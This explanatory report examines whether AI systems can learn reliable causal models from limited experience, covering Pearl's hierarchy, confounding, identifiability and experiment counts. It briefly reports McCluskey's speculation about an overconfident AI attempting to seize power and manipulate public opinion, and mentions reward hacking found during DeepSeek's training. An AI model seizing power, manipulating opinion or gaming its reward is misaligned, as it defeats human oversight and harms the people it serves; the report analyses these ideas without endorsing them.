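# Can AI systems learn reliable causal models of the world from limited experience?

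## What is a causal model, and when is it reliable?

A causal model describes which things influence which, and how. It predicts what will happen if someone acts, as well as what someone who only watches will see. Doctors, engineers and generals use such models, mostly unwritten, whenever they do something for the first time. The main difficulty is knowing whether an AI system with little experience of some part of the world could predict the effects of its own actions there. The writer Peter McCluskey suggested in 2023 that the first artificial general intelligences would be weaker at this than at other intellectual tasks. Such a weakness would matter most in undertakings such as war, which nobody can rehearse in full.

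### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Questions about seeing concern how one fact changes what we expect of another, such as when a symptom makes a disease seem more likely. Questions about doing concern what would follow from an action, such as whether taking an aspirin would relieve a headache. Questions about imagining concern what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and that records of what happened therefore cannot by themselves settle what an action would do.

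An invented hospital shows how far apart the levels can lie. The example comes from Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to some disease (R = 1), which nobody can measure. The doctors can see whether a patient has hypertension (Z), they decide whether to give a drug (X), and the patient survives or dies (Y). Three equations generate everything that happens:

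- Z = 1 if R = 1 and U₁ = 1; otherwise Z = 0.
- X = U₂ if Z = 1, and X = 1 − U₂ if Z = 0.
- Y = R if X = 1. If X = 0, then Y = U₃ for resistant patients and Y = 1 − U₃ for the rest.

The U's are independent noise terms for whatever the model leaves unexplained. They equal 1 with probability 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7 respectively. A structural causal model is a set of equations like this, with one equation per variable that gives its value from its direct causes and noise. Under these equations, 95% of resistant patients have hypertension and nobody else does. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all other patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

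Out of 10,000 patients, the equations give these numbers on average:

| | Took the drug | Of these, survived | Did not take it | Of these, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 2,150 | 2,150 | 350 | 245 |
| Not resistant | 750 | 0 | 6,750 | 2,025 |
| All | 2,900 | 2,150 | 7,100 | 2,270 |

The hospital's records don't separate patients by resistance, so an analyst would have only the bottom row. Survival among those who took the drug, written P(Y = 1 | X = 1), is 2,150/2,900, or 74%. Among those who did not, it is 2,270/7,100, or 32%, so the drug appears highly effective.

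Now suppose a health official orders the drug for everyone. This is an intervention, meaning that someone sets a variable from outside, regardless of the value it would otherwise have taken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) represents an intervention by replacing the equation for that variable and leaving the others unchanged. Here, X = 1 replaces the doctors' prescribing rule. All 2,500 resistant patients live and all 7,500 others die, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 25%. If the official bans the drug instead, 1,750 resistant patients and 2,250 others live, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is 40%. Survival is therefore 15 points lower when everyone takes the drug than when no one does, even though in the records it was 42 points higher among patients who took it.

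Resistance is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together whether or not either affects the other. Resistance (R) causes hypertension (Z), which prompts the prescription (X), and resistance also improves survival (Y). In a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, this is R → Z → X → Y, with a further arrow R → Y. An intervention on X removes the arrow from Z to X, so resistance no longer influences who gets the prescription and cannot bias the comparison.

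The same equations give a survival rate of about 47% if doctors give the drug only to patients with hypertension, all of whom are resistant. That is higher than under either blanket policy. So the doctors' habit was sensible, but it would have been a mistake to read its results as a recommendation for everybody.

The level of imagining deals with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, of the 4,830 patients who went without the drug and died, only the 105 resistant ones, or 2.2%, would have lived had they taken it. No trial can observe this directly, because nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it.

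### Why the table is not enough

An analyst who never measures resistance can still get the right answers from this hospital's records. The trick is to compare patients within each level of hypertension and then weight the levels by how common they are in the whole population:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z.

With the drug, survival is 100% among patients with hypertension and 1.6% among the rest. Weighting these rates by each group's share of patients (23.75% have hypertension) gives 25%. The chapter *The Effects of Interventions*, in a textbook by Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell, derives this adjustment formula. It works here because resistance affects prescribing only through hypertension, a fact about the graph that the analyst has to supply.

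Which of two treatments looks better can depend on whether the comparison accounts for who received each one. In a 1986 study of kidney stones, cited in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 cases (78%) and a small-puncture procedure in 289 of 350 (83%). Yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because surgeons had used it for most of the large stones, which were harder to treat. After adjusting for stone size, *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) puts the success rate at 83.2% for open surgery and 78.2% for the puncture procedure.

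*Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) keeps the same counts but changes the story. The two groups are now patients with low and high blood pressure, measured after treatment, and one of the treatments works by lowering blood pressure. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure hides this benefit, so the advice reverses and the treatment with the better overall total is the right choice. The table alone is not enough to distinguish the two situations. One also has to know that stone size comes before the operation, while this blood pressure reading comes after the treatment.

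### Predicting the next observation

AI researchers talk about world models more often than causal models. A world model is whatever a system uses to predict how its surroundings will change, including after its own actions. The term is loose, and Kori and Russo (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that people apply it to simulators, to networks that predict the next observation, and to the implicit knowledge inside a large generative model.

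Only some world models are causal models, as the hospital example shows. A network trained on the records to predict each patient's outcome will learn that 74% of patients survive after the entry "drug given". That is correct as a forecast of the next record, but it doesn't measure the drug's effect on survival. A planner that used the forecast to choose a policy would give everyone the drug.

According to Kori and Russo, a prediction of what follows an action can be read as a prediction of the action's effect if the actions were random, or more generally if no unmeasured factor influenced both the action and the outcome once the model has accounted for the recorded state. Each action must also have had some chance of occurring in each state. Otherwise the prediction is "only a predictive conditional". A machine that learns from its own randomly chosen actions meets these conditions almost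 automatically. One that learns from logs of other people's actions often does not, because those people may have known things that are missing from the logs.

Prediction accuracy may not reveal errors of this kind. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) built a simulated system of four objects in a ring, each affecting the next, along with three irrelevant variables. During training, a hidden factor made the irrelevant variables track the action closely, and in the test the correlation reversed. They gave one model a built-in preference for actions that enter the system at a single point. In every test case, it picked an irrelevant variable as that point. They then ran the simulator twice from the same saved state, with and without the action, and trained the model to match the immediate difference between the two runs. It now found the right object in 99.95% of cases, though they had also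 adjusted another setting without testing that change separately. The model with the lowest prediction error in the comparison had no representation of where the action entered. The training method that fixed the error requires saving a system's state and replaying it exactly, which is impossible in a hospital.

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in agents built from several language-model components, the damage from a gap between what follows an action and what the action causes can spread along several paths at once.

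### What "reliable" means

In this report, a causal model is reliable if it correctly predicts the effects of actions nobody has tried, stays accurate when conditions change, and comes with justified confidence. It need not be complete or written as equations.

Researchers can test a model on untried actions by withholding some interventions from its training and having it predict their results. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes tests of this sort, including interventions on unfamiliar objects and interventions with delayed effects. It predicts that purely predictive models will handle substitutions they saw in training but degrade sharply beyond them. If such models instead match explicitly causal ones on the withheld interventions, given equal computing power, the paper says the case for building in causal structure would be overstated.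 This seems the right approach, since it judges a model by its answers, however it produces them.

A reliable causal model must also remain useful when conditions change. If the hospital's doctors started prescribing by coin flip, survival among patients who take the drug would fall from 74% to 25%, although the drug and the disease had not changed. The network trained on the old records would overestimate their survival by 49 percentage points. In the causal model, only the prescribing equation would need replacing, because the equations for hypertension and survival would still hold. The causal model also helps if resistance becomes more common. Once more than half of all patients have it, treating everyone is better than treating no one, and someone with the model can work this out before seeing any new patients. Interviewed in *Racing for Cause* (Sandusky, 2024), Dhanya Sridhar, a machine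 learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, describes "cause" as shorthand for relationships that stay stable however the rest of a system changes.

A distribution shift is a change between the situations a system learned from and those it acts in. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, treat many such shifts as interventions on the process that produces the data. They score an agent by its regret, which is how far its expected result falls short of the best available policy's. In the original hospital, dosing everybody has a regret of about 22 points against the rule based on hypertension. They acknowledge that some shifts do not fit naturally into their framework, such as a change in which variables the environment contains. A weapon that nobody knew existed would presumably be an example.

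Reliability also involves calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Causal claims can be uncertain because the sample is limited or because the causal assumptions may be wrong, and ordinary error bars cover only the first source. With ten million hospital records, an analyst could give the 74% figure to several decimal places and still be badly wrong about the policy. Pearl describes a procedure that takes in assumptions, data and a question, and returns an estimate with its margin of error. If the assumptions and data cannot determine an answer, the procedure instead labels the question non-identifiable. (A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it under stated assumptions.) But the data cannot always test the assumptions. Pearl notes that the assumptions have no testable consequences in the simplest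 graph with a confounder, where one measured variable affects both treatment and outcome. The margin of error may therefore be accurate about sampling uncertainty but leave out the possibility that the graph is wrong.

### What "limited experience" means

People use the phrase for at least three different shortages, and the cure for one may do nothing for another.

A system may have few observations. With records of 40 patients, about 12 of whom took the drug, an analyst could easily misjudge the 74% figure by 25 points. With 10,000 patients, the likely error shrinks to a point or two. Sample efficiency, meaning how little data or interaction a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, matters here. But more records of the same kind only bring the analyst's estimate closer to 74%, which doesn't answer the official's question.

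A system may instead have many observations but few experiments. A trial that assigned the drug by coin flip to 400 patients would nearly always reveal that it does harm on average, while a naive reading of ten million records would suggest that it helps. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, studies how children learn causes, using a box that lights up when certain objects are on it. Her team at first placed the objects for the children, but she told Sandusky that the children always wanted to try them on the machine themselves.

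The last shortage is of relevant cases, which even a system that knows a great deal can lack. A doctor treating the first patients with a new disease knows pharmacology but has no earlier cases of that disease to learn from. A large language model asked about a new war has read about hundreds of others, but none between the same two armies with the same weapons. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar point in the same set of interviews, saying there is "no repository of data for 10,000 crises of humankind". General knowledge can still help a lot in such a situation, because it can supply the causal graph. Anyone who knows that surgery does not determine how large a kidney stone was beforehand can read the 1986 table correctly without running a new trial. But a graph borrowed from other cases may be wrong about the arrow that matters, even if those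 cases resemble the new one in every other way.

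## Why might causal modelling lag behind other abilities?

McCluskey made his suggestion in passing, in a post about whether an overconfident AI might try to seize power and fail. He pictured AIs "mostly smarter than any single human", built through advances like those of the previous decade. He thought such an AI would beat a government or a large company at tasks where experience gives decent feedback, such as manipulating public opinion. It would probably find war harder, because war requires causal models that are hard to test. He guessed that the first general AIs would be "somewhat weak at creating these causal models compared to other IQ-like capabilities".

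This is a modest claim, and McCluskey offered no evidence for it. It covers only the first general AIs, and it compares their causal modelling with their other abilities rather than with human abilities. An AI could therefore be worse at causal modelling than at other tasks and still plan a war better than any human general.

McCluskey did not spell out his reasoning, but it probably runs roughly as follows:

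1. An AI's skill at a task grows fastest where its attempts get fast, cheap and clear feedback.
2. Claims about what causes what in large, one-off events get very little feedback of that kind.
3. So AIs will become good at such claims later than they become good at, say, proving theorems.

Part of this is close to a truism, since causal beliefs that are hard to test are more likely to be wrong, whether a human or an AI system holds them. The link between feedback and skill is more interesting, and it depends on how companies train AI systems.

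### Learning from answers that a program can check

Companies first train a language model to predict text. They then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the kinds of attempt that score highly more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which a program checks each answer, and lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable areas.

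The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its use of this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those with the correct final result (and the right format). Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to how far each stood from the group's average:

A = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

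If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions in each, or about 5.3 million scored answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without the model being given worked solutions to copy during this training.

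The method works by comparing several answers to the same question. To score 16 campaign plans, someone would have to fight the same war 16 times from the same starting position. But a general carries out only one plan, so nobody sees what the other 15 would have done. The hospital had the same difficulty with patients who went without the drug. Even the one visible result is a poor measure of the plan, because a good plan can fail through bad luck.

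Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that to practise a task, an AI must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt scored automatically (quoted in Willison, 2025). A real war meets none of these conditions. In the same essay, which MarketNews reposted, Karpathy includes strategic tasks among those that lag. He writes that skills nobody can check have to come from generalisation or from weaker methods such as imitation.

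Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify a solution. Verification is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results track quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. One of Wei's examples of a hard-to-verify task is causal. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits the population would take years.

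Companies train models on questions that have no answer key, usually with a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls human feedback necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. But a judge who reads a campaign plan can only say whether it looks good, not whether it would work. DeepSeek found that long training against a preference model could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without getting better at the task. It used that kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of training.

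### What AI is good at in late 2026

Progress in mathematics fits the claim about feedback very well. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was a problem that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. But AI was still not better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, wrote Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, since otherwise its speed would have produced far more of a flood of results. Two months later OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions, as reported by Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*.

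On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI and written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof. It's hard to imagine better feedback on a proof.

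Programming looks similar. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Yet Anthropic found large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

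None of this shows that AI is bad at causal modelling. One of Anthropic's examples is a good piece of causal reasoning. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. These tests were interventions in the sense of the previous section, on a system where results came within minutes. If there is a lag, it should appear where such tests are slow or impossible, as McCluskey's wording implies.

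Uneven ability does not by itself show that slow feedback holds causal modelling back. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every related version of a question. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Answers to such questions are easy to check, so slow feedback does not obviously explain the failures.

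### Engineers, strategists and practice

In *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, Knight Lee (2024) made a similar argument to McCluskey's about strategy. Lee wrote that the only way to measure long-term wisdom is to let an agent make a decision and wait years to see whether its goals have advanced, while engineering ability is much easier to evaluate. Lee also argued that evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to improve human judgement but little reason to make us good engineers, because one person could invent a spear and everyone else could copy it. People may therefore be as inefficient at engineering as they are at mental arithmetic, which would make it easier for AI to overtake them there than in strategy.

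Lee presented this as a possibility, and conceded that an AI might make better decisions than people by thinking longer and with less ego. In 2024, Lee thought AI was about equally poor at engineering and wisdom. AI has since improved at software engineering, as the argument would suggest, but that is only one kind of engineering, and the improvement is not yet evidence about AI's ability at strategy.

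Seth Herd replied to Lee that people learn wisdom mainly from accounts of what others tried, rather than from their own long-term decisions, and that an AI can read far more of these accounts than any person. Lee accepted the point but doubted that it would help much. People tend to pass on stories that are surprising or confirm their beliefs, and they leave out important details, so a reader already needs some judgement to learn the right lesson. Reading more of a biased record might therefore only make someone more confident in a wrong model.

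Tom Reed applies the argument about practice to nearly everything outside coding. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI companies won't automate their own research and soon afterwards reach superintelligence in other fields, as they hope to, because most skills need practice and the companies lack the data to practise on. For example, Reed is fairly confident that no AI company has data that would answer the causal question of which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's war effort most.

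Reed argues that even if AI learns to do more with less data, as people usually predict, this won't help where there are no relevant data at all. For most tasks, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps that people took. Training on this material is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed says that Claude writes well about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, and thinks this is because its training favoured advice that looks good over strategies that win.

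Reed calls the essay's claims "bombastic", and some of them do seem too strong. In a footnote, Reed accepts that AI could already help people design better drones faster, and doubts only that it could do the whole job without crashing prototypes or getting advice from the front line. One commenter objected that a model's ability to generalise can jump suddenly during training. If so, data from a few industries where AI is easy to deploy might be enough. The drone example is still hard to rebut, because someone has to find out what happens to the drones.

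### Can thought replace experience?

Thane Ruthenis disputed the premise about practice in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (May 2023). A rule of thumb is a generalisation that some action tends to work in a certain environment for a certain goal. Ruthenis argued that the rule can be worked out from the structure of the environment and the goal, so practice adds no further information once that structure is known. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe can see that the centre is a good first move without playing a game.

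The hospital example supports this. Its equations give the drug's effect without a trial, but the analyst did not have them. Ruthenis acknowledged that trial and error is often the most efficient way to learn how an environment works, so the dispute is about how much of an environment's structure an AI could learn by other means.

Commenters gave examples where they thought an AI could not get enough information. Small irregularities in a pinball table change where the ball goes, so no intelligence could play an unfamiliar table expertly from a photograph. A camera recording the ball crossing each part of the table a few times could provide what it needs, though, without thousands of games. Another commenter noted that software already screens molecules for new drugs, yet most of them still fail, often in rats and mice. A third argued that nobody can calculate the behaviour of a rocket engine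 or of global politics from the laws of physics, so people have to use much coarser models and do experiments to find out which ones work.

Ruthenis answered that existing data often contain more information than people have extracted from them. For example, the program AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from data that scientists already had. An engineer could also build a rocket that worked the first time by doing small experiments on the physics, without testing a prototype, though this would usually cost too much. AlphaFold did learn without new experiments, but it had a large archive of measured protein shapes to check its predictions against, so it also shows what AI can do when feedback is plentiful. Kording pointed out that there is no such archive for humanity's crises.

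### Transfer and simulation

An AI might become a good investigator in fields with fast feedback and then apply the same habits elsewhere. Anthropic has some evidence that judgement improves along with other abilities. It chose 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher was about to take a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice could be improved on, so the increase between models is more informative than either percentage alone. The problems also came from AI research, which is close to what the models had practised.

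In another of its experiments, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

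Kruer (2026) argues in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that current models generalise well only to tasks very close to those in their training. Pure mathematics is the best case for AI because a theorem already specifies exactly what would count as success. Elsewhere, experts have to write that specification themselves, which can take more effort than the work itself. Kruer says a typical processor project has about three times as many engineers specifying and testing the chip as designing it.

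Simulators could supply the missing practice, since a simulated war can be rerun many times. *ReSyn* (2026) describes how to generate practice environments automatically, each with a program that marks answers right or wrong. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) replaces exact checks with learned ones for tasks that have no reference answer. Both approaches allow training on more tasks, but neither guarantees that a system that scores well will succeed in the real world. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that even a fully automatic check can differ from the real goal, and rates this gap as low for mathematics and medium for answering questions by search.

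For a simulated war the gap could be very large, because the simulator's builders had to decide what causes what. An AI that trains in it learns their causal model, including the mistakes. Reed adds that some relevant facts, such as what customers will want, don't exist until people act. Simulation would probably work better with more variety. A system that practised in thousands of worlds with different rules could not succeed by memorising one set, and might learn to work out the rules of a new world.

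### What each side should expect

If practice is what matters, AI systems should do well on causal problems where they can run many quick tests, and much worse on problems of similar difficulty where they can't. Training on one kind of causal problem should raise scores on that kind and do little for related kinds. In an unfamiliar environment, a system should need a lot of experience before it acts well. Lee's version also implies that human strategists will keep an advantage over AI for longer than human engineers will.

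If general ability carries over to causal modelling, new models should improve about as fast on causal problems they weren't trained for as they do in mathematics. They should need only a few well-chosen experiments to learn how an unfamiliar environment works, and skills they learn in simulators should still work on real systems.

High scores on written causal puzzles would fit either view, since a company can train a model on puzzles with answer keys just as it does on maths problems. A low score from one model is weak evidence too. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* describes checkability as a map of what AI will automate next, but such a map shows only the order of tasks, not how long the later ones will take. Better evidence would come from giving successive models the same causal problems, with and without the chance to run tests, and seeing whether the difference shrinks.

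## How much experience does it take to identify causes?

A learner can fail to find causes because it reasons badly or because its data don't contain the answer. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out a good deal about which causal questions can be answered from data, and their results hold for any learner, however intelligent. If an AI system fails on a question that can't be answered from its data, that doesn't show it is bad at causal modelling, so anyone who tests AI systems needs to know these limits.

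### Different causes, same data

Suppose records show that cities with more police have more crime. Crime may lead cities to hire police, or extra police may record more crimes. The records alone don't settle which, because any pattern in two variables splits both ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

The first product corresponds to X causing Y, and the second to Y causing X. Poverty could also cause both X and Y, with neither affecting the other.

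A treatment may affect recovery even when the two are completely uncorrelated. Bareinboim and colleagues describe records in which half of the patients take a treatment, and the recovery rate is 50% both among those who take it and among those who don't. The treatment may do nothing, or the patients may fall into four hidden groups of equal size. Two groups take the treatment, and one of them would recover and the other would die with or without it. The other two don't take it. One of these would recover either way, while the other dies but would have recovered with treatment. Both explanations fit the records, but under the second, treating everybody would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

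A third variable removes only some of the ambiguity. Suppose X starts a yes-or-no rumour by telling Z, who tells Y, and each listener gets it wrong 10% of the time. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, X and Y agree 82% of the time. They would agree just as often if the rumour had passed from Y through Z to X, or if Z had started it and told them both, so a survey of the three people's beliefs could not distinguish these cases. Persuading X that the answer is "yes" would show whether the rumour starts with X, because Y would then believe "yes" 82% of the time if it does and 50% of the time if it doesn't.

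The three graphs X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same independencies. In all three, once you know Z, also knowing X doesn't help you predict Y. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) explains that two graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a place where two variables with no direct link both point to a third, as in X → Z ← Y.

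Observation can sometimes reveal the direction of causation when two unrelated causes share an effect, a pattern called a v-structure. The causes become correlated when we look only at cases where the effect occurred. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting, and they are unrelated among cars in general. But among cars that won't start, an empty tank is more likely if the battery is good.

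Three variables have 25 possible causal graphs if loops and hidden common causes are ruled out. Observational data, however plentiful, can at best narrow these down to one of 11 groups. Only four graphs can be identified exactly this way, namely the graph with no arrows and the three whose only arrows point from two of the variables into the third (a v-structure).

### What the causal hierarchy theorem says

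Bareinboim and colleagues prove a more general result about Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. Write M ~ᵢ M′ if two structural causal models agree on every statement at level i. A higher level j collapses to level i for the true model M* if the following holds for every model M with the same observed variables:

if M* ~ᵢ M, then M* ~ⱼ M

The causal hierarchy collapses when the facts at a lower level settle all the facts at a higher one. Under the causal hierarchy theorem, the models for which any such collapse occurs have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

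Observational data alone never determine the effects of actions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes this as the mathematical form of the rule that correlation never implies causation without assumptions. The proof constructs an alternative to the true model that reproduces the data exactly. If the variables are related, a single hidden factor sets all of them in the alternative model and none of them affects any other, so changing one has no effect on the rest.

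Experiments rarely determine what would have happened to an individual under a different treatment, though they can in special cases, such as when the outcome Y always equals the treatment X. Suppose a perfect trial finds 50% survival with and without a drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took it and died would have died anyway in the first case but lived without it in the second. A trial that only compares survival rates can't distinguish the two cases.

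Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference. Assumptions can still help by shrinking the set of possible models, as the one about prescribing did in the hospital example. An agent can also learn by experiment, since acting gives it data on the effects of its actions.

### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, ask how many experiments are needed to find the whole causal graph of N variables. Each experiment randomises a chosen set of variables and measures the rest. Randomising a variable removes the arrows into it, so the experiment can show what the variable influences but not what influences it.

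An experiment that randomises exactly one of two variables therefore tests whether that variable directly affects the other. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether they are directly linked, but may not show the direction. Randomising both reveals nothing about the link. In the worst case, establishing whether and in which direction two variables are directly linked requires either a test in each direction, or a test in one direction and an experiment that randomises neither.

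If each experiment randomises only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to identify the causal relations among N variables, when N is greater than two. No strategy can guarantee success with fewer, even one that chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the last. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, about log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough.

With 16 variables, this means 15 experiments of the first kind or 5 of the second. The five work by repeated halving:

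| Experiment | Variables randomised | Pairs tested in one direction for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9–16 | 64 |
| 2 | 5–8 and 13–16 | 32 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12, 15 and 16 | 16 |
| 4 | All even numbers | 8 |
| 5 | None | 0 |

The first four experiments test all 120 pairs in one direction. The fifth, which is pure observation, is needed because the first four all randomise variable 16 and so cannot show whether any other variable affects it. An experimenter who can randomise at most four variables at a time needs 7 experiments. With 1,000 variables and no such limit, 10 experiments are enough, compared with 999 when randomising one variable at a time.

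These numbers are small, but they depend on strong assumptions. There must be no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the sample. The data must also show exactly the independencies that the graph implies. For systems with hidden common causes, Eberhardt and colleagues could only conjecture that N single-variable experiments would be enough, or 2 log₂(N) experiments that each change several variables. With 16 variables, that would be 16 or 8 experiments. Prior knowledge of the graph can reduce the number needed.

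The bounds give the number of experiments but not how much data each one needs. Eberhardt and colleagues acknowledge that statistical problems are critical in practice. Each of the five experiments would require a large sample, collected while an experimenter controlled up to eight variables.

### How much data each experiment needs

Take the simplest experiment, which compares the average outcome in two randomised groups. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases in each group is

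n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where δ is the size of the effect and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors for detection to be that likely (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ², or 15.7σ²/δ².

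In the hospital, the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points and σ² is about 0.21, so about 150 patients per group would be enough. If the drug lowered survival by only one point, the trial would need about 34,000 per group. Halving the effect always quadruples the sample needed. A more intelligent learner would need just as many patients if it had only the averages to work with, but a learner can do better by measuring something less noisy or by knowing more about the mechanism.

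Searching for a whole graph is also difficult because it requires many tests. If 16 variables are independent, an analyst who tests all 120 pairs at the 5% threshold should expect about six false links.

### Effects that nearly cancel

Methods that search for causes in observational data usually assume faithfulness, which means that the only independencies in the data are those that the graph implies. The assumption fails if two effects cancel out. Suppose exercise makes people eat more, which adds weight, but also burns it off directly:

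- Food = 0.5 × Exercise + noise
- Weight = 0.8 × Food − 0.39 × Exercise + noise

The numbers are invented, and exercise and the noise terms each have a variance of 1. The net effect of exercise on weight is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.39, or 0.01, even though each separate effect is large. The correlation between exercise and weight is 0.008, and detecting it reliably would take about 130,000 people.

With a thousand people, a standard method called the PC algorithm would usually find no correlation between exercise and weight, and so rule out a direct link. The data would then look like a v-structure, where two variables both cause a third, and the algorithm would report that exercise and weight both cause eating. This reverses the arrow between eating and weight, so anyone who believed the result would expect a diet to have no effect on weight.

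Suppose the analyst knows the order of events and that there are no hidden common causes. They can then compare people who eat the same amount, and fewer than 100 people are enough to show the direct effect of exercise. In this example, knowing the order reduces the number of observations needed by well over 100,000. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) point out in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that faithfulness is not a problem in a three-variable system of this form once the order is known.

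Uhler and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Robins and colleagues that, without such knowledge, no fixed sample size is enough for every faithful system. Many discovery methods will find the right answer for any particular faithful system with enough data, but there is always another system in which the effects come closer to cancelling, and the analyst can't tell in advance which one they have. If exercise had a direct effect of −0.399 instead of −0.39, the number of people needed would rise to about 13 million.

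Near-cancellation was common when Uhler and colleagues simulated random systems with effects spread evenly between −1 and 1, using 10,000 graphs for each setting. With ten variables and an average of two direct links per variable, about 90% of the systems had at least one real dependence with a correlation below 0.01, and about 70% had one below 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes roughly 80,000 observations, and detecting one of 0.001 takes roughly 8 million.

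Requiring every direct effect to be strong helped when the graph was sparse but made little difference when it was dense, because effects along different paths can cancel and a dense graph has more paths between two variables. But missing one dependence doesn't necessarily make the whole graph wrong. The result applies most clearly to methods like the PC algorithm, and it also depends on how large effects are in real systems, which nobody knows in general.

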